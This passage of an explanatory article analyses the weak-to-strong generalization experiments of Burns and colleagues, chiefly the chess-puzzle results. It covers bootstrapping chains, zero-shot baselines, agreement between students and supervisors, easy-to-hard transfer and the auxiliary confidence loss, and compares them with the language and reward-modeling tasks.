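More labels might also help, up to a point. Mistakes with no pattern tend to cancel out over many examples, and fresh puzzles are harder to memorize than puzzles the student has already seen four times. How much more labels would help depends on how many of the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern, which the direct results don't establish.

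The chain itself probably accounts for much of the improvement. Otherwise, tripling the data would have to improve a directly supervised student whose performance curve was flat, and the curves were flattest with the smallest supervisors, whose labels were mostly wrong. This is a judgment, though, because nobody has reported the experiment for these models. Other researchers could run the same controls on open models.

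The additional data that a chain needs may not matter much for chess, because Lichess has millions of puzzles and the chain needs no additional correct answers for them. The intermediate models are also smaller than the final student, so training them should take comparatively little compute. For tasks with few suitable examples, a chain would have to divide them among its steps, leaving fewer to train each model.

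### How mistakes travel up a chain

A chain can also pass on mistakes. Suppose the original supervisor often wrongly captures defended pieces. Its labels contain many such captures, so the next model may learn to prefer them too. When that model labels new puzzles, some of its labels repeat the mistake. The final student then trains on data that doesn't show that the mistake began with a much weaker model.

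How much of a supervisor's habitual mistake survives the chain depends on how faithfully each student copies it. In an invented example, the supervisor makes the mistake in 20% of the puzzles. If each of three students copies half of the habit, the rate falls to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. If each copies nine tenths of it, the final student still makes the mistake in about 15% of the puzzles. A student trained directly by the original supervisor that copied half of the habit would make it in 10%. The three-step chain ends with a lower rate than that only if each student copies less than about 79% of the habit, because 0.79³ is roughly a half.

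The intermediate models also add their own mistakes, which a student trained directly on the weakest model's labels would not be trained on. Because the labels don't indicate confidence, the next model may learn a wrong move as firmly as a right one, even if its teacher only slightly preferred that move.

Another part of the side experiment on science questions suggests that systematic mistakes are more likely to survive than random ones. Burns and colleagues added random errors to the labels from the restricted version of the student. After training on these labels, the student was about as accurate as the restricted model had been before they added the random errors, having learned the systematic errors but not the random ones.

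If chess models behave similarly, a chain should remove mistakes that follow no pattern early on. The remaining mistakes would be regular and so easier for later models to learn, which means later steps might recover less than earlier ones. This would also help explain why bootstrapping failed to improve reward modeling. But the side experiment was artificial, because it used simple classifiers and guaranteed that the student could imitate its supervisor. A smaller chess model's mistakes may be harder for a larger one to copy.

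In the 2024 version, Burns and colleagues add that future work could study whether bootstrapping leads to "model collapse", a loss of quality and variety when models train on the output of earlier models over several generations. The chess chain has some protection against this because each model is first pretrained on data that includes games between strong human players, and learns from another model's moves only during finetuning. What the model already knows about chess can counteract mistakes in the labels.

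### Why a model can't do the same for itself

Bootstrapping depends on each model being larger than its teacher. In a similar procedure, a model relabels data for another copy of itself, so the student is no larger than the teacher. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) tested such a procedure in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* and found that it made performance worse.

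The experiments used open Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and eight datasets covering skills such as mathematics, planning and reasoning about time. A smaller model labeled the training questions, and a larger model trained on its answers. The larger model then answered the same questions, and a second version of it trained on these new answers. The second version got fewer questions right than the first.

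The larger model's new answers were more accurate than the original weak labels, but training on them produced a worse model. Training on a mix of the two worked better than using the new answers alone, but no better than using the weak labels alone.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. They argue that training the larger model on its own answers reinforces its existing mistakes, while a different model's answers offer more variety. They also found questions that the weak model had answered correctly but the larger model got wrong even after training on the correct answer. Relabeling replaces those correct answers with mistakes.

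The chess chain differs from Zhou and colleagues' experiment in two ways that could explain why it worked. Each new student in the chain is larger than its teacher and can have knowledge the teacher lacks, whereas a copy of the same size has the same knowledge and tends to make the same mistakes. The chain also uses new puzzles at every step, while Zhou and colleagues had the model relabel questions it had already trained on. Because their experiment differed in both ways and used tasks other than chess, it doesn't show which difference matters more.

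The result also limits how far the chain arithmetic applies. In the example, r is fixed at 40%, and the chain recovers 40% of the gap in one step, 52% in two, 61% in three and 76% in six, so adding another intermediate model always helps. But as the number of steps grows, each student becomes more like its teacher, and the chain starts to resemble a model relabeling data for itself. At some point r should therefore fall, and more steps would stop helping or even do harm. Burns and colleagues report only three-step chains in chess, so their results don't show how many steps would work best. Without ground-truth labels, a real supervisor would also have trouble telling when the chain was too long.

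## What the untrained baseline, agreement and puzzle difficulty show

Some of the larger student models solved fewer chess puzzles after finetuning on a much weaker supervisor's moves than they did before finetuning. PGR can be positive despite this loss because its baseline is the supervisor's accuracy, not the student's accuracy before finetuning. Burns and colleagues found the loss by testing the pretrained models. They also measured how often students chose the same move as their supervisors, and how well models solved hard puzzles after training only on easy ones.

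### Models with no finetuning

The zero-shot baseline is a pretrained model's accuracy on the test puzzles without finetuning. The model continues the game record in the prompt. Burns and colleagues call this a strong baseline, and it rises with model size.

With direct weak supervision from the smallest models, students of every size ended up close to their supervisor's accuracy. Untrained models improve as they get larger, so at some size they can overtake those students, and beyond that size a larger student loses more accuracy from its training. Training can therefore have a large effect even when PGR is near zero. GPT-4, for example, may have gone from playing fairly good moves to playing about as well as a tiny model.

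Burns and colleagues report that students fell below the zero-shot baseline "in some cases" when their supervisors were much weaker, but give no accuracies. They also plotted the bootstrapped models against this baseline. Bootstrapping raised the accuracy of large students most, so it should have lifted some of them back above the baseline, but they don't report how many.

PGR can be positive even when finetuning has made a model worse. In an invented example, a supervisor solves 20% of the test puzzles. A much larger model solves 40% with no finetuning, 30% after finetuning on the supervisor's moves and 60% after finetuning on correct moves. PGR is (30 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 25%, even though finetuning on the supervisor's moves reduced the larger model's score from 40% to 30%.

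The zero-shot baseline can be put on the same scale by treating the untrained model as if it were a student:

PGR with no training = (zero-shot accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

In the example this is 20/40, or 50%. Any student of the same size, with the same supervisor, whose PGR is below 50% would have done better without training on the weak labels. So even the 40% PGR that some chess pairs reached doesn't by itself prove that the weak labels helped.

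The students behind the 40% figure, though, probably did improve on their untrained versions. They were only somewhat larger than their supervisors, which had trained on 50,000 correct moves. A slightly larger model with no such training may well solve fewer puzzles than the supervisor. In that case the PGR with no training is negative, and any student that outperforms its supervisor also outperforms its untrained version. The doubt mainly concerns large gaps in model size, where an untrained student can solve far more puzzles than a finetuned supervisor.

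### What the student should be compared with

PGR was designed to measure how far a student gets beyond its supervisor, and it does that correctly in the example. It leaves open whether the student needed the supervisor. Someone deciding whether to train a model on weak labels would want to know how the result compares with doing nothing. A ratio for that purpose would start from the zero-shot baseline:

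(student accuracy − zero-shot accuracy) / (strong ceiling − zero-shot accuracy)

For the student in the example, this gives −10/20, or −50%.

Burns and colleagues disclosed the chess comparison in an appendix but didn't propose another metric. Later criticism has focused more on training on weak labels than on PGR itself. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) argue in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* that such training teaches a strong model its supervisor's mistakes and can damage abilities it already had. They finetuned GPT-3.5 on pirate-style answers written by a smaller model, Falcon 7B. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the original GPT-3.5 gave "conduct", "construct" and "destruct". The finetuned version replied in pirate dialect that it would instruct the user to come up with rhyming words, but gave none.

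Their mathematical argument uses a simplified model in which the task is to estimate a linear function. The weak labels are systematically wrong in one way, and the pretrained model in another. For a student trained on those labels, the expected error is at least

(1/(1 + η))² × B + (η/(1 + η))² × A + a term that is never negative

where B is the squared bias of the weak labels, A is the squared bias of the pretrained model, and η is the strength with which training holds the student near its starting point. If η is 0, the student's error is at least B, so a pretrained model whose own bias was smaller gets worse. If η is very large, the student hardly changes and keeps its original bias. A compromise between the two may improve on both, but it can't remove the error.

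A chess student that falls below its zero-shot baseline resembles the case with a small η. It learned from strong players' moves in pretraining, and then five passes through the labels of a model that found few of the best moves pulled it a long way toward those labels. The resemblance is loose because choosing a chess move is not a linear estimation problem.

As a remedy, Somerstep and colleagues put some of the weak model's answers into the strong model's prompt as examples, had the strong model answer the remaining training questions, and finetuned it on those answers. The strong model thus takes the style or type of answer from the weak model but supplies the content itself. In chess, this would probably prevent the worst drops in performance, since the labels would be the strong model's own moves, but it is less clear whether the strong model would improve much beyond its zero-shot baseline.

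The baseline matters less when an untrained model performs badly. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama2-70b, an open model, scored much lower on two sets of mathematics problems zero-shot than when it could learn from a weaker model's examples. In that case, weak supervision brought out ability the model hadn't shown without it. The paper also found the differences in PGR between weak supervisors not very informative.

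*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses an "outperforming ratio" alongside PGR. It compares the weakly supervised student with a strong model trained directly on the correct labels used to train the supervisor. If the second model does better, there is no practical reason to involve the supervisor. This comparison is useful when correct labels are scarce but available. It would reveal little in the chess experiment, because the supervisor had 50,000 correct moves, and a large model trained on those would presumably perform about as well as the strong ceiling.

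In their recent work with AI research agents, Wen and colleagues still measure PGR from the weak model's accuracy, but they include zero-shot prompting among the baseline methods. This baseline is useful because a high PGR can come largely from what the strong model could already do. For example, a method that their agents developed on chat preferences also worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code.

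Zero-shot accuracy also depends on the prompt. Wen and colleagues used a prompt that had been optimized for pretrained models, but the chess prompts contained only moves. If the pretraining games included the players' ratings, a prompt that began with two very high ratings might have drawn better moves from the same models. The published baseline could then understate how well the untrained models could play, and more students would score below a baseline measured with the better prompt.

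### How often students repeated the supervisor's move

Supervisor-student agreement is the share of test puzzles on which the two models choose the same move, right or wrong. Neither model trained on these puzzles, so the student can't agree just by memorizing a label. Burns and colleagues report that agreement was high in all three kinds of task under direct weak supervision, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

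Agreement at that level means the two models share mistakes. They can both be right only on puzzles the supervisor solves, so any agreement beyond the supervisor's accuracy must consist of identical wrong moves. For example, if a supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles and its student makes the same move on 45%, they play the same wrong move on at least 15%. The figure is higher if the student misses some puzzles that the supervisor solves.

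Burns and colleagues take this as a sign that students imitate their supervisors' errors. But some of the shared errors may come from pretraining. Both models learned from the same games, so both may overlook a defended piece that human players often overlook, without the student having learned the mistake from the supervisor. The strong ceiling model could serve as a control because it has the same size and pretraining as the student but never trained on the supervisor's moves. If the student shared many more errors with the supervisor than the ceiling model did, the weak labels would be the likely cause. Burns and colleagues mention no such comparison for chess.

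Agreement between student and supervisor fell as the students got larger. This surprised the researchers, because larger models have more capacity to fit their training labels and all the students were trained to reproduce the supervisor's answers. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited finetuning data. Earlier researchers had seen a similar effect in knowledge distillation, where a network trained on another's outputs often fails to match them even when it is large enough to do so.

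A student that copied its supervisor's every move would have a PGR of zero, so a student must sometimes disagree to score higher. But lower agreement isn't always an improvement, because a student can disagree by playing a better move, by playing a different bad move, or by missing a move that the supervisor found. In the following invented example, the supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles, and all figures are shares of the whole test.

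| Student | Agreement | Both correct | Same wrong move | Only student correct | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 25% | 25% | 7% | 32% |
| Large, if it finds better moves | 40% | 27% | 13% | 15% | 42% |
| Large, if it makes other mistakes | 40% | 22% | 18% | 8% | 30% |

Agreement drops by 10 percentage points in both versions of the large student. In one version, accuracy rises by 10 points. In the other, the student repeats fewer of the supervisor's errors than the small student does, but mostly makes different errors instead, which is easy in a position with many possible moves. It also fails some puzzles that the supervisor solved, so it is slightly less accurate than the small student.

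For the language and reward modeling tasks, Burns and colleagues plotted agreement separately for examples the supervisor got right and examples it got wrong. They published only the overall figure for chess, so readers can't tell how much of the fall in agreement came from the student avoiding the supervisor's bad moves and how much came from abandoning its good ones.

With the smallest supervisors, accuracy stayed level as the students got larger. If agreement fell for these supervisors as it did in general, then any additional puzzles the larger students solved on their own were offset by puzzles they no longer solved together with their supervisors.

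A preliminary experiment supports the same conclusion. Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, hoping to make the supervisor's errors harder to learn. The students reproduced the weak labels less well, particularly early in training, but ended up no more accurate. The researchers don't say which tasks they used, so the result may not come from chess.

### Training on easy puzzles with correct labels

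Some of a weak supervisor's labels are wrong, and the errors are probably concentrated among the harder puzzles, so the student also sees few correct answers to hard ones. To separate these two problems, Burns and colleagues tested what they call easy-to-hard generalization. They finetuned models only on easy puzzles with ground-truth labels, so there were no errors to copy.

The researchers defined "easy" by puzzle Elo, using six upper limits from 800 to 1300 in steps of 100. They drew 50,000 random puzzles for each limit except 800, where there were too few, so they used 25,000. They also trained models on puzzles of every difficulty and on only hard puzzles, those rated 2000 or above. Untrained models were again the baseline.

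On the full test set, the models trained on easy puzzles generally beat the zero-shot baseline and performed well even when the difficulty limit was 800. On the hard test puzzles, they did about as well as the untrained models or slightly worse.

These results are compatible because most puzzles are not hard. If Lichess ratings followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, roughly a fifth of puzzles would be rated above 2000. If a model improved from 50% to 62% on the other four fifths and stayed at 10% on the hard ones, its overall accuracy would rise from 42% to about 52%.

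The improvement did reach beyond the training range. Looking in more detail at the limits of 900 and 1200, Burns and colleagues found that models often beat the zero-shot baseline on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. For a human player that would be a considerable distance. The Elo formula gives the chance of solving a puzzle as

1 / (1 + 10^((puzzle rating − player rating)/400))

A person who solves half of all puzzles rated 900 would be expected to solve about 3% of those rated 1500. The comparison gives an idea of how much the two groups of puzzles differ in difficulty for people, but it doesn't measure how many the models solved.

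The slight loss on hard puzzles is less certain than the absence of a substantial gain. If the hard test puzzles were those in the main test set of 5,000, there were perhaps 900 of them. For two models that each solve about 20% of these, the standard error of the difference is nearly 2 percentage points, so a decline of two or three points at a single model size could be chance. The loss is more convincing as a pattern across several sizes and limits, which is how Burns and colleagues describe it.

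A possible explanation for both results is that easy puzzles teach a rule that fails on some harder ones. The untrained model predicts what a person would play, and a few thousand puzzles are enough for it to learn that a strong tactical move is always available. In the easy sample puzzle, that move was a capture with check. If captures and checks are more common among the answers to easy puzzles, a model trained only on easy puzzles may learn to favor such moves. This would help with many medium-difficulty puzzles, but not with a quiet move like the queen move in the hard sample.

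### Errors in the labels and gaps in their coverage

The experiment shows that wrong labels are only one obstacle. Removing every mistake from a weak supervisor's labels would leave mostly puzzles the supervisor could solve. A student trained on those might improve on average but not on the hardest puzzles, where help from a stronger model is most valuable. This may be one reason that keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels stopped helping once the labels were reasonably accurate, since a supervisor is likely to be most confident about easy cases.

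Wrong labels still seem to account for more of the loss in average accuracy. Training on 25,000 correct moves from very easy puzzles raised models above the zero-shot baseline, but training on 50,000 weak labels from puzzles of every difficulty sometimes left them below it. The models trained on weak labels had more examples and a wider range of positions, so their losses are hard to explain without the label errors.

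This interpretation is incomplete because the lack of improvement on hard puzzles could mean either that training on easy puzzles doesn't transfer or that finetuning of any kind does little for hard puzzles. If models trained on correctly labeled hard puzzles scored well above zero-shot on hard puzzles, then finetuning can help, and the easy puzzles lacked something that the hard ones supplied. Burns and colleagues include these models in their charts but don't discuss the models' accuracy on hard puzzles in the text.

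Puzzle Elo is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for a model, since it reflects people's success with the whole solution. But the ratings are evidently related to difficulty for models too, because the gains from training on easy puzzles faded at high ratings. If there were no relation, the easy puzzles would be like a random sample, and training on them should have helped about as much at 2200 as at 1200.

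Imperfect difficulty ratings probably make transfer from easy to hard puzzles look better than it is. Some low-rated puzzles in the easy training sets will be hard for models, and some high-rated puzzles will have an obvious first move. The difference between the two groups might be larger if the ratings separated them more cleanly. Burns and colleagues raise the same concern about another experiment, in which GPT-4 rated the difficulty of language examples by comparing them in pairs.

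For the language tasks, they also used a model-based measure of difficulty, the smallest model that consistently solved an example after training on ground-truth labels. Applying this measure to chess would show whether the failure on hard puzzles persists when difficulty is defined by what models find hard. For supervision by people, however, human difficulty is more relevant, since people would label the problems they find easy and leave the rest.

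### How the study's two reservations apply to chess

These checks help in assessing the 2023 study's two main reservations about its comparison with superhuman AI. One is pretraining leakage, the possibility that skilled human work in the pretraining data made the models' abilities unusually easy to bring out. In chess, the zero-shot baseline shows that part of the skill was present before any finetuning, since a large model could already solve puzzles from a bare list of moves.

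Pretraining leakage would normally make weak-to-strong results too optimistic, so the poor chess results at large gaps between supervisor and student are more worrying. The strong models could already solve some puzzles before finetuning, yet training on weak labels improved their accuracy only a little or reduced it. But Burns and colleagues also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning. If so, it raised the zero-shot baseline more than it raised the finetuned students' accuracy. If an ability never appeared in the pretraining data, the model might score poorly before finetuning, and weak supervision would have less accuracy to reduce.

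The researchers ran one experiment without this kind of leakage, using images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two DINO models, which had learned from images without classification labels. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained a simple classifier on their internal representations, using AlexNet's answers for 40,000 images. AlexNet identified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The smaller student reached 60.7%, with a ceiling of 63.7%, and the larger one reached 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%.

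Performance gap recovered (PGR) was 58% for the smaller student and 42% for the larger, so weak supervision can bring out a latent ability. The larger student was more accurate but had a lower PGR because its ceiling was much higher. Chess students might behave differently, since finetuning changed the whole model and gave it more opportunity to learn the supervisor's errors.

The other reservation is that future models may copy human errors more easily than these students copied the errors of smaller models. The fall in agreement makes this more pressing. If larger students agreed less with their supervisors because a small language model's mistakes are unfamiliar and hard to predict, agreement might not fall in the same way with a human supervisor, whose mistakes would be familiar.

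Chess would be convenient for testing this, because people of every playing strength could supply the labels. Burns and colleagues propose a similar test, not specific to chess, in which third-graders supervise the strongest models. Labels from players rated 1800 or higher might be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's labels, because the pretraining data included games by such players. Beginners' mistakes would be less common in that data, so they might be harder to imitate.

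## How the chess results compare with the language classification tasks

Under direct weak supervision, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on the language classification tasks but less of it in chess. Burns and colleagues also changed the training loss in a way that roughly tripled PGR on the language tasks when a very small model supervised a very large one, but this change doesn't carry over easily to chess. The two kinds of task differ in so many ways that the study can't show why their results differ, although some explanations fit better than others.

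### Results under direct weak supervision

On the language tasks, median PGR was above 20% even when the student had many orders of magnitude more compute than its very weak supervisor. It rose with the size of both supervisor and student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. In reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two replies a person preferred, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

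| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR with the weakest supervisors | Above 20% | Close to 0 | Roughly 10% |
| Better results | Often above 50%, for the largest students | Above 40%, for some pairs with a small gap | Almost never above 20% |
| PGR as the student grows | Rises | Falls | Roughly constant |
| Most successful method | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | Extra finetuning on conversations |

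A rising PGR means the language students' accuracy improved with size, since their ceiling was generally rising too. For example, with a supervisor that is right 60% of the time, a medium student with a 75% ceiling and a PGR of 40% would score 66%. A large student with a 90% ceiling and a PGR of 50% would score 75%. The accuracy of the larger chess students, by contrast, seems to have stalled.

Chess may be less unusual than a comparison with the language results suggests, because chess is a single task and the language figures are medians over 22 datasets, which hide the datasets that behave differently. On some of the 22, accuracy fell with model size even after training on ground-truth labels. Burns and colleagues published a graph for every dataset but replaced the names with numbers for confidentiality. A reader might therefore find a language dataset whose curves resemble the chess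 curves, but couldn't identify its task.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

Direct weak supervision penalizes a student for every departure from the weak labels, including departures that correct a mistake. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that reinforces the student's own answers. For a task with two classes, 0 and 1, the loss on an example x is

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂(x))

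where f(x) is the probability the student gives to class 1, f_w(x) is the probability the supervisor gives to it, and f̂(x) is the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from a target. The target in the left-hand term is the weak label, so this term teaches the student to imitate the supervisor. In the right-hand term the target is the student's own rounded answer, so this term pushes the student to become surer of what it already believes. The weight α sets the balance between them.

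Minimizing this loss is the same as training the student on a blended target, (1 − α) × f_w(x) + α × f̂(x). Suppose the correct class is 1, the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.3, and the student gives it 0.8, so that f̂(x) is 1. With α at 0, the target is 0.3, and training pulls the student toward the wrong answer. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, so the student becomes less confident but still answers correctly. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.825, and the student becomes slightly more confident in its correct answer. This blending also reinforces the student's mistakes, so it helps only if the student is right often enough when it disagrees with the supervisor.

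Over the first 20% of training, the researchers gradually raised α from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. This presumably gives the student time to learn what the task is from the weak labels before the loss reinforces the student's own answers.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor, Burns and colleagues report a PGR of about half without the loss, presumably because that supervisor is larger than the smallest one. On many datasets the student recovered almost the entire gap. However, the loss made smaller students slightly worse. It also had little effect or did harm on some datasets, including those where larger models were less accurate even when trained on ground-truth labels.

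The loss seems to have worked as intended. Students agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the weak labels it had trained on.

### Could the loss work in chess?

Neither version of the paper reports a chess result for the confidence loss, and Burns and colleagues don't say whether they tried it. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, mentions in passing that the 2023 study found the loss ineffective in chess. That remark might come from the published paper's statement that bootstrapping is the best method for chess, but the statement doesn't establish that the researchers compared bootstrapping with the confidence loss.

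One part of the method clearly depends on having few classes. When rounding the student's probabilities to 0 or 1, the researchers set the cutoff for each batch so that exactly half of the examples counted as class 1, rather than fixing it at 0.5. In a batch of 32, the 16 examples with the highest probabilities received a 1 and the rest a 0. This roughly matched the true proportions in the language datasets, which were approximately balanced. It also prevents a student slightly biased toward one class from reinforcing that bias until it gives the same answer every time.

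Chess has no comparable proportion to enforce, because a move such as "Qxc1+" is illegal in most positions and nobody knows in advance how many puzzles in a batch should have it as their answer. Burns and colleagues say that the balancing step is practical only with a few classes. For unbalanced classes, they suggest estimating the proportions from the supervisor's predictions, but chess has thousands of different moves, so most estimates would be based on a few examples.

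Omitting this step might not matter much, because it had a small or neutral effect in most of the language experiments. A chess version of the loss could simply blend the supervisor's move with the move to which the student gives the highest probability. But this would reinforce the student's existing predictions, and in chess the pretrained student has learned to predict the moves people usually play, some of which are mistakes.

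Burns and colleagues mention a variant of the confidence loss that might suit tasks where the model writes text. Its target multiplies the supervisor's probability for each answer by the student's and rescales the results to add up to 1. In preliminary experiments, it improved on direct weak supervision on two language tasks but did worse than the main confidence loss. To use it for chess, the labels would have to include the supervisor's probabilities for several moves, because if a label gives one move a probability of 1 and every other move 0, multiplying by the student's probabilities and rescaling leaves it unchanged.

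### Differences in the design of the experiments

The tasks differ in what the models answer, what the labels contain and how the training runs:

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Two | Typically thirty or more legal moves, plus any other text | Two |
| Weak label | Probabilities for both classes | A single move | Probability that one reply is better |
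| Passes through the weak labels | At most two | Five | One |
| Early stopping | Yes, using weak labels | No | No |
| Form of the answer | New classification head | Generated text | New scoring head |
| Data behind the main result | Median over 22 datasets | One dataset | One mixture of comparison data |

In the language tasks, a new final layer called a classification head replaces the part of the model that picks the next piece of text. It produces two scores, one for each class, so the student can't give an invalid answer, whereas a chess student can write an illegal move. Early stopping in the language tasks ended training where the student best matched a separate set of weak labels. This is fair because a real supervisor would have weak labels too.

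The researchers ran no experiment that changed just one of these factors between chess and the language tasks, though they could have. They turned multiple-choice questions into two-class tasks by pairing each question with one candidate answer and asking whether that answer was correct. Chess puzzles could be converted the same way, by pairing each position with a candidate move and asking whether that move is best. If PGR then rose with student size, the form of the answer would be the likely cause of the difference between the chess and language results. Training chess students for two passes with early stopping would separately test the effect of the training schedule.

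### What a disagreement is worth

The language classification tasks have only two possible answers, so a student model that doesn't copy a wrong label must be right, whereas in chess it can avoid copying a wrong move and still play a different wrong one.

A supervisor is right on 60% of the test examples. Its student agrees with it on 90% of those examples and on 70% of the ones it gets wrong. With two classes, the student is right on 54% of all examples by agreeing with correct answers (0.9 × 60%) and on another 12% by disagreeing with wrong ones (0.3 × 40%). Its accuracy is therefore 66%, 6 points above its supervisor's.

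Now suppose the same pattern of agreement occurs in chess, and a quarter of the student's departures from wrong moves hit the best move. The student still gets 54% by agreeing with correct moves, but its departures from wrong moves add only 3%. Its accuracy is 57%, lower than its supervisor's, although the two students agree with their supervisors equally often. In general,

student accuracy = w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − b) × q

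where w is the supervisor's accuracy, a is the rate of agreement on its correct answers, b is the rate of agreement on its wrong ones, and q is the share of departures from wrong answers that are correct. With two classes, q is always 1. In this chess example, q would have to be 50% for the student just to match its supervisor.

The penalty is smaller when the supervisor is poor. If the supervisor solves only 20% of the puzzles and the other rates stay the same, the student loses 2 points by abandoning correct moves and gains 6 by replacing wrong ones, so it reaches 24%. The student would break even with a q of about 8%. This may be why chess students still usually beat their supervisors, if only slightly. With a ceiling of 70%, the 4-point gain is a PGR of only 8%.

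The number of possible answers could therefore explain low PGR in chess, but it doesn't obviously explain why PGR falls as the student gets larger. A larger model solves more puzzles before any finetuning, so it should pick the best move more often when it disagrees with the weak supervisor. If it does, larger students should benefit more from disagreeing, and the fall in PGR needs another explanation. For example, finetuning might suppress the larger student's existing chess ability, or the ceiling might rise faster than the student can improve.

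Another task in which models write text slightly supports the idea that large gaps between supervisor and student are harder in such tasks. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) trained models to write replies people prefer, and reports that a 7-billion-parameter model improved more when it learned from another model of that size than from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. But the quality of the supervisor changed along with the gap, and the method isn't direct weak supervision. The paper also found larger gains when a 3-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one than when a 1.5-billion-parameter model supervised a 3-billion-parameter one.

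### Reward modeling also has two possible answers

Reward modeling shows that a choice between two answers doesn't guarantee good results. Its PGR was only about 10%, even though it uses probability labels and a new final layer, as the language tasks do, and a student model that disagrees with a wrong label is always right.

PGR can be that low even if students disagree with a larger share of the supervisor's wrong labels than of its correct ones, because there are more correct labels to disagree with. Suppose a reward model supervisor is right 65% of the time and the ceiling is 70%. A student that agrees with 90% of the supervisor's correct labels and 80% of its wrong ones scores 65.5%, which gives a PGR of 10%. With only two choices, disagreeing with a wrong label always gives the right answer, so the student gains 7 points that way, but it loses 6.5 by disagreeing with correct labels.

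In the 2024 conference version, Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not naturally represent the comparison between two replies. To make the task more familiar, they first finetuned the student on the conversations themselves, as ordinary text without the human ratings. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. Adding early stopping on ground-truth labels, which a real supervisor couldn't use, brought PGR to 30–40%. They propose trying the extra finetuning in other settings but report no chess version. In chess it would presumably mean more training on game records, and the models had already seen many of those.

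### Supervisor accuracy and overfitting

The language classification tasks have two balanced classes, so even a poor supervisor's labels are mostly right, whereas a small chess model's labels can be mostly wrong. This difference is consistent with the very low PGR with the smallest chess supervisors, but it can't by itself explain why PGR fell as students got larger, because all the students of a given supervisor trained on labels of the same quality.

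Overfitting could cause such a fall if it affects larger students more. In the other two kinds of task, Burns and colleagues found that students with supervisors much weaker than themselves often began to lose accuracy well before finishing one pass through the data, and the chess students made five passes.

Early stopping on weak labels recovers part of the performance lost to overfitting. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, while the best stopping point would have raised it by 15. A similar improvement in chess would still leave the largest chess students far behind the language students, unless overfitting hurt them much more over five passes through the data than it hurt the language students over two.

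For language pairs with a large gap between supervisor and student, using ground-truth labels instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 points under direct weak supervision, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. This suggests that much of the confidence loss's benefit came from keeping students from learning their supervisors' mistakes late in training.

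A short training schedule isn't enough to produce a high PGR either. Reward modeling students made only one pass and still had a low PGR, and even stopping at the best point raised it by just 5 points. In chess, the ceiling models, which were trained on correct labels, may also have benefited from five passes. If so, a shorter schedule would have lowered the ceiling too, and PGR might have risen partly for that reason.

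### How easily students copy errors

A supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how good its labels are for training. In several experiments with artificial labels, all on classification tasks, Burns and colleagues kept accuracy the same and changed the kind of error.

One was the side experiment on science questions, in which students improved much more on random errors than on errors they could reproduce exactly. In another, the researchers finetuned language models on several sets of labels for the same dataset. Starting from the correct labels, they flipped enough of them to match a real supervisor's error rate, but chose different examples to flip:

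- random examples
- the longest or the shortest examples
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the examples on which it was most confidently correct

PGR varied widely between these sets, even though each contained the same number of errors. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often improved early in training and then began to copy the errors. Students overfit much faster when the errors fell on the longest examples, a pattern that is easy to learn. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

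In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to each prompt in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student only had to repeat it. Average PGR under direct weak supervision fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, and the results varied considerably between tasks.

These experiments make it plausible that chess supervisors' errors were easier or more harmful to copy than those of language supervisors. However, nobody ran the corresponding tests in chess, and the agreement figures don't support this explanation. Agreement fell as students got larger in all three kinds of task. If larger chess students had been copying more, agreement should have risen in chess.

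Students agreed less with their supervisors in all three settings, but PGR rose on the language tasks, stayed roughly constant in reward modeling and fell in chess. The effect on PGR depended on where the students disagreed and what they answered instead. On the language tasks, agreement fell especially strongly on examples the supervisor got wrong, where each disagreement produces a correct answer.

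### What the students knew before finetuning

The language tasks may have been closer to what the models learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues think it very likely that simple science questions like those in one of the datasets appeared in the pretraining data in some form. The pretraining data also included chess games, so the difference could be in how much relevant material the models saw for each task, or in how directly that material showed the right answer. Science texts usually state the correct fact, but a game record shows the move somebody played, which may not be the best one.

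Models without finetuning also behaved differently on the two kinds of task. In a test on seven language datasets, most model sizes did poorly with only a short instruction, and even with five worked examples in the prompt, only the largest models came close to the accuracy of finetuning. In chess, models without finetuning were a strong baseline when given only the game record. Weak labels on a language task may therefore improve the student a lot just by showing it what kind of answer to give. A chess model already continues the game with a move, so it has less to learn from labels that are often wrong. This would help explain why weak supervision sometimes made large chess students worse than they were without finetuning, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

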